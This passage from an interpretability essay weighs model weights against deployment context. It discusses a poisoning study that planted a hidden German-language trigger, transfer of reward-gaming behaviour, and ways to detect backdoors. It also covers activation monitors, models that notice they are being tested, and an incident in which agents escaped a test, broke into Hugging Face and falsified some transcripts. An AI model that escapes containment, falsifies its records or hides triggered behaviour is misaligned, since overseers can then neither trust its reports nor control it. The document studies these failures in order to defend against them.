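where $p(c_0)$ is how often a run starts from that context and $q$ is the probability of the response. The weights $\theta$ determine only $p_\theta$. The people who deploy the model, and the world they deploy it in, determine the rest.

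How often obstacles occur in deployment can change which of two models is safer. Suppose model A breaks a rule in 30 per cent of tasks that contain an obstacle and in 1 per cent of the others, while model B does so in 10 and 5 per cent. If one task in 20 contains an obstacle, A breaks a rule in about 2.5 per cent of all tasks and B in about 5.3 per cent. If half the tasks contain one, the figures are 15.5 per cent for A and 7.5 per cent for B. Even someone who understood both sets of weights perfectly could not tell which model was safer without knowing how common obstacles are. A model's own behaviour also affects how many obstacles it meets, since one that checks an account's balance before paying a bill will get fewer error messages.

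The weights only partly explain why a model acted as it did on one occasion. The transcript shows what the model had read and what its tools had returned. With both, a researcher can change one sentence and see how the probabilities change, as the investigators of the Mythos 5 incident did with its summaries. Chance also limits the explanation. If an attack had a probability of 60 per cent, the weights and context can explain that probability, but not why this particular run ended in an attack.

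A transcript without the model is incomplete too. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not restart that model from an edited context. It also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

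### A disposition that ordinary use may never trigger

The best reason to study weights is that a model may have dispositions that nobody has yet seen in its behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a particularly well-hidden one. They fine-tuned (further trained) the small open model Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer only in German had written 5,000 of the lists, in response to prompts from a user called Michael. These 5,000 contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German.

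Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Adding the harmless lists had made the hidden behaviour appear. Extra training does not explain the change, because training for equally long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

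Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the first 5,000 lists, so training could link the German to either. Let $t$ be the strength of the link to the task and $g$ the strength of the link to the name. With $n_p$ lists from the German-speaking copy and $n_c$ clean ones, their simplified model amounts to choosing $t$ and $g$ to minimize

$$n_p(1 - t - g)^2 + (A + n_c)\,t^2 + B\,g^2$$

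The first term is the error on the lists written for Michael. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so they penalize a link to the task. $A$ and $B$ represent the cost of changing the original model, and $B$ is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. If we set the derivatives with respect to $t$ and $g$ to zero, we get

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + B/n_p + B/(A + n_c)}$$

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $A = 50$ and $B = 1500$, $g$ is 0.03 without clean lists and 0.76 with 100,000 of them. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the number task, so $g$ determines the answer. The formula also explains why removing the name from every example eliminated the effect, but it does not cover some of their other results, such as the influence of the training algorithm.

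They found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. The training examples showed an assistant gaming a task's scoring under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that instruction. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. Under an ordinary assistant instruction it was 4.5 per cent, close to the untrained model's rate.

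A tester could easily miss the German backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions Michael, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 93 per cent chance of producing no German answers. A service that receives a million prompts a day would answer about 72 of them in German. The disposition to answer in German is in the weights whether or not any prompt mentions Michael.

However, Clarke and colleagues tested only what their models wrote and did not examine the models' internals. Their experiments show that there is something for an internal method to find, and that inspecting batches of training data separately may miss it, but they do not show that an internal method would succeed. They also used small models and chose the triggers themselves.

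### What people have found without the trigger

Khilar looked for backdoors in a suspect model's weights without running the model. The method compares how the suspect and several clean models differ from the model they all started from. It measures how strongly the changes act on each token and picks the token for which the suspect is most unusual. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, that token was part of the trigger phrase.

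The method found the trigger but not the mechanism. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew the method could also train the model to avoid detection without weakening the backdoor. A correct trigger word is still valuable to a security team, but for someone who wants to know how the model produces the behaviour, it is a clue about where to start.

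Bulut compared weights with behaviour more directly. Some of the models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour of writing code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A program wrote a one-page summary of the changes in each model's weights, and a language model judged whether the changes included anything suspicious. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 models with the backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. When it read a summary of how each fine-tuned model's predictions differed from the original's on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47.

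The gap between 40 and 46 could be due to chance, but Bulut found a much larger one for models fine-tuned through small added matrices, a very common method that needs fewer computing resources. For these models, the reviewer found 41 of 48 backdoors from the predictions and none from the weights. Although the person checking the predictions does not know the trigger, the check can still work if training the backdoor also slightly raises the probability of the wrong address on ordinary tasks, too little to change what the model writes. So running a model on ordinary inputs can sometimes reveal a hidden disposition, if one looks at its probabilities as well as its replies.

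The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar leak inside the network. A reference model is trained to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text, so its training does not push it to copy a behaviour that such text never triggers. The two models then differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour and somewhat on prompts with related meanings, which can lead an investigator to the trigger. A trigger unrelated in meaning to any of the test prompts would be harder to find this way.

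Internal findings can also help predict behaviour on new inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of predicting whether a model will answer correctly on questions unlike those already studied. Internal features that cause the model's answers predicted this better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. The path channels of the Sokoban network remained useful on a much larger board for the same reason. This counts against the idea that an internal explanation is valid only in the setting where it was found.

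But the tasks Huang and colleagues used included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. Predicting whether one answer will be right requires looking much less far ahead than predicting where an agent will be after 50 actions.

### Why an internal method still needs inputs

Apart from methods like Khilar's, most interpretability tools analyze a model's activity, which requires an input. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that the features a method learns depend on the dataset it learned them from. The apparent meaning of a direction in the network's activity can also change with the dataset. But they also warn that any finite set of behavioural tests leaves out some settings.

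Suppose a feature is active on legal language and on any French text. A researcher who studies it with English text will see it activate only on contracts and court rulings, and may label it "law". If the model is then deployed in a French-speaking office, the feature will also be active on text that has nothing to do with law. The label was accurate for the researcher's texts but doesn't fit the office's, although neither the weights nor the feature has changed.

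A feature can have different effects in different contexts even if its meaning stays the same. If a model either complies or refuses, we can write the probability of complying as $\sigma(b + f)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the evolved networks, $b$ comes from the rest of the context and $f$ is the feature's contribution. When $b = 0$, a contribution of 2 raises the probability from 50 to 88 per cent. When $b = -8$, the same contribution raises it from 0.03 to 0.25 per cent. An experimenter who tested only the second context might conclude that the feature has no effect.

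Researchers can partly predict such effects from the weights. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes an early report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. These connections help a researcher choose which features to test, but the size of the effect in the example above still depends on $b$.

A third difficulty is that an agent's actions change what it reads next. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) objects that existing methods treat each input in isolation, while an agent's decision depends on the whole history of its reasoning and the environment's responses. Sharkey and colleagues likewise observe that most work on mechanisms covers a single step. They add that an agent's environment may be too hard to model formally, in which case no one could prove how the agent will behave in it.

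Small errors build up over many steps. If an internal analysis correctly predicts 98 per cent of an agent's actions, and its errors are independent, it will get every action right in only about 36 per cent of 50-step runs. Some errors will not matter, because the agent may reach the same result by another route. Others may matter more than this calculation implies, because the first wrong prediction leads to a context the analyst did not expect. Ger and Barak's student network shows how much a loop can magnify a slight difference in output.

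*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues for explaining the whole system in which a model works. That may be the right aim for someone responsible for a product made of a model, a database and several tools, but studying one part is still useful. If the system exposed private data because the database returned the wrong customer's file, the fault lies outside the model, and a researcher can establish this more easily by knowing what the model does with a correct file. One drawback of methods that question a model over several turns, according to the same paper, is that the interpretation depends on how the conversation went, so another investigator may reach a different one.

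### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey described a substantial change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

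One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people may miss more if they read only its text. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decisions. Answering such questions about a particular occasion requires both the model's internal activity and its context.

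Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. One language model turns a snapshot of activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

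That kind of evidence is relevant to the deployment context because a model that recognizes a test may act differently outside it. A description could still be wrong, since training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such a monitor reads the model's activity in whatever contexts arise, so nobody has to predict those contexts, but it cannot give a warning in advance. A monitor on Clarke and colleagues' model might detect nothing unusual until someone mentioned Michael.

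Under the new priorities, researchers still cannot ignore what happens inside a model, because the monitors read it. The priorities reflect a judgement about which work will be useful soon, not proof that a full account is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar choice a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more hopeful about fuller accounts and argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in very large models. If Cammarata is right, it will be easier to work out what a model would do in a given context, but no easier to know which contexts its users and tools will create.

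### How far the comparison with evolved agents holds

A language model's weights, like an evolved network's full equation, determine its responses but not which inputs it will get. This mathematical part of the comparison holds for networks of any size. Some other lessons transfer less well, and not only those about timing. Evolution tested each agent in one small world, so there is little reason to expect a general rule behind accidents such as Fitzpatrick's agent avoiding very narrow objects. A language model learns from an enormous variety of text, so some of its methods are more likely to work on untested inputs. But language models can acquire accidental responses too, as the German answers to Michael show.

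How much a language model depends on the loop also varies with its task. A model that translates one paragraph has nearly everything it needs in the prompt, so it resembles the largely disembodied agents that compared two objects, but a model that spends a week repairing software depends on test results that its own changes produce. Applying a general conclusion from the circle-catching agent to both models would be a mistake.

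Researchers who study evolved agents could also test their methods the way backdoor researchers do. Khilar and Bulut knew which models contained a hidden behaviour, so they could count how many their methods missed. Bulut could also count false alarms, using 320 clean models. Bullock had asked for a similar check on Beer's method, using an agent known to contain representations. Researchers could evolve 20 agents to catch diamonds only after a brief flash and another 20 to ignore the flash, then give all 40 to analysts who do not know which is which. The analysts' mistakes would provide an error rate, which dissecting a single agent cannot.

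### A study that could decide how much each kind of evidence adds

To measure what an explanation from the weights misses, researchers could use it to predict how models will act in closed loop in environments where the analysts have never seen them. They would need several models, some with planted behaviours, and two sets of environments, one for practice and one for the final test. The environments should differ in how tools and users respond, not just in the wording of the task.

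Three teams would have the same time and computing budget. An internal team would get the weights and the model's activity on a fixed collection of general texts. A behavioural team would get transcripts of complete runs in the practice environments but no access to the model's internals. A combined team would get both. All three would get the same description of each test environment, since otherwise the internal team would have to guess the contexts in which the model will run.

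The organizers would have to forbid every team from running the complete model in a test environment, because otherwise anyone with the weights and a copy of the environment could make an excellent prediction without understanding anything. The aim is to test how much the analysts have learned from the evidence.

For each model and environment, a team would predict the probability of a defined outcome, such as breaking a stated rule. The organizers would then run the model many times and calculate

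$$E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (\hat p_k - f_k)^2$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the prediction in case $k$, $f_k$ is the share of runs with that outcome and $m$ is the number of cases. A smaller $E$ is better. With 200 runs and a true probability of 10 per cent, the observed share will typically be off by about two percentage points, so even a perfect prediction would have an average squared error of about 0.00045. The teams should also have to beat a simple rule that always predicts the average rate from the practice environments.

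The teams would also predict single replies to given contexts, with no loop. If the internal team did well on single replies and badly on complete runs, it would understand the model's responses but not the situations they lead to. If it did badly on both, the loop would not be its main problem.

Researchers have already made parts of this comparison. Bulut gave one reviewer evidence from weights or from running the model. Huang and colleagues tested internal predictions on unfamiliar questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model better when they could use descriptions of its activity. None of the three asked for predictions of closed-loop behaviour in new environments. A pilot with evolved agents would be easy to run, because researchers know every equation of the agents' worlds and can run thousands of trials in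 minutes.

The choice of test environments could easily decide the winner. If many of them contained a trigger that never appeared in practice, the behavioural team would have almost no chance. If they differed mainly in how a tool reports errors, the internal team would be disadvantaged, because its general texts might contain nothing similar. The organizers should therefore publish the errors for each type of environment separately. They should also ask each team which change to the context or network would alter the outcome, then make that change. This would reveal whether a team had predicted well from a reliable correlation alone.
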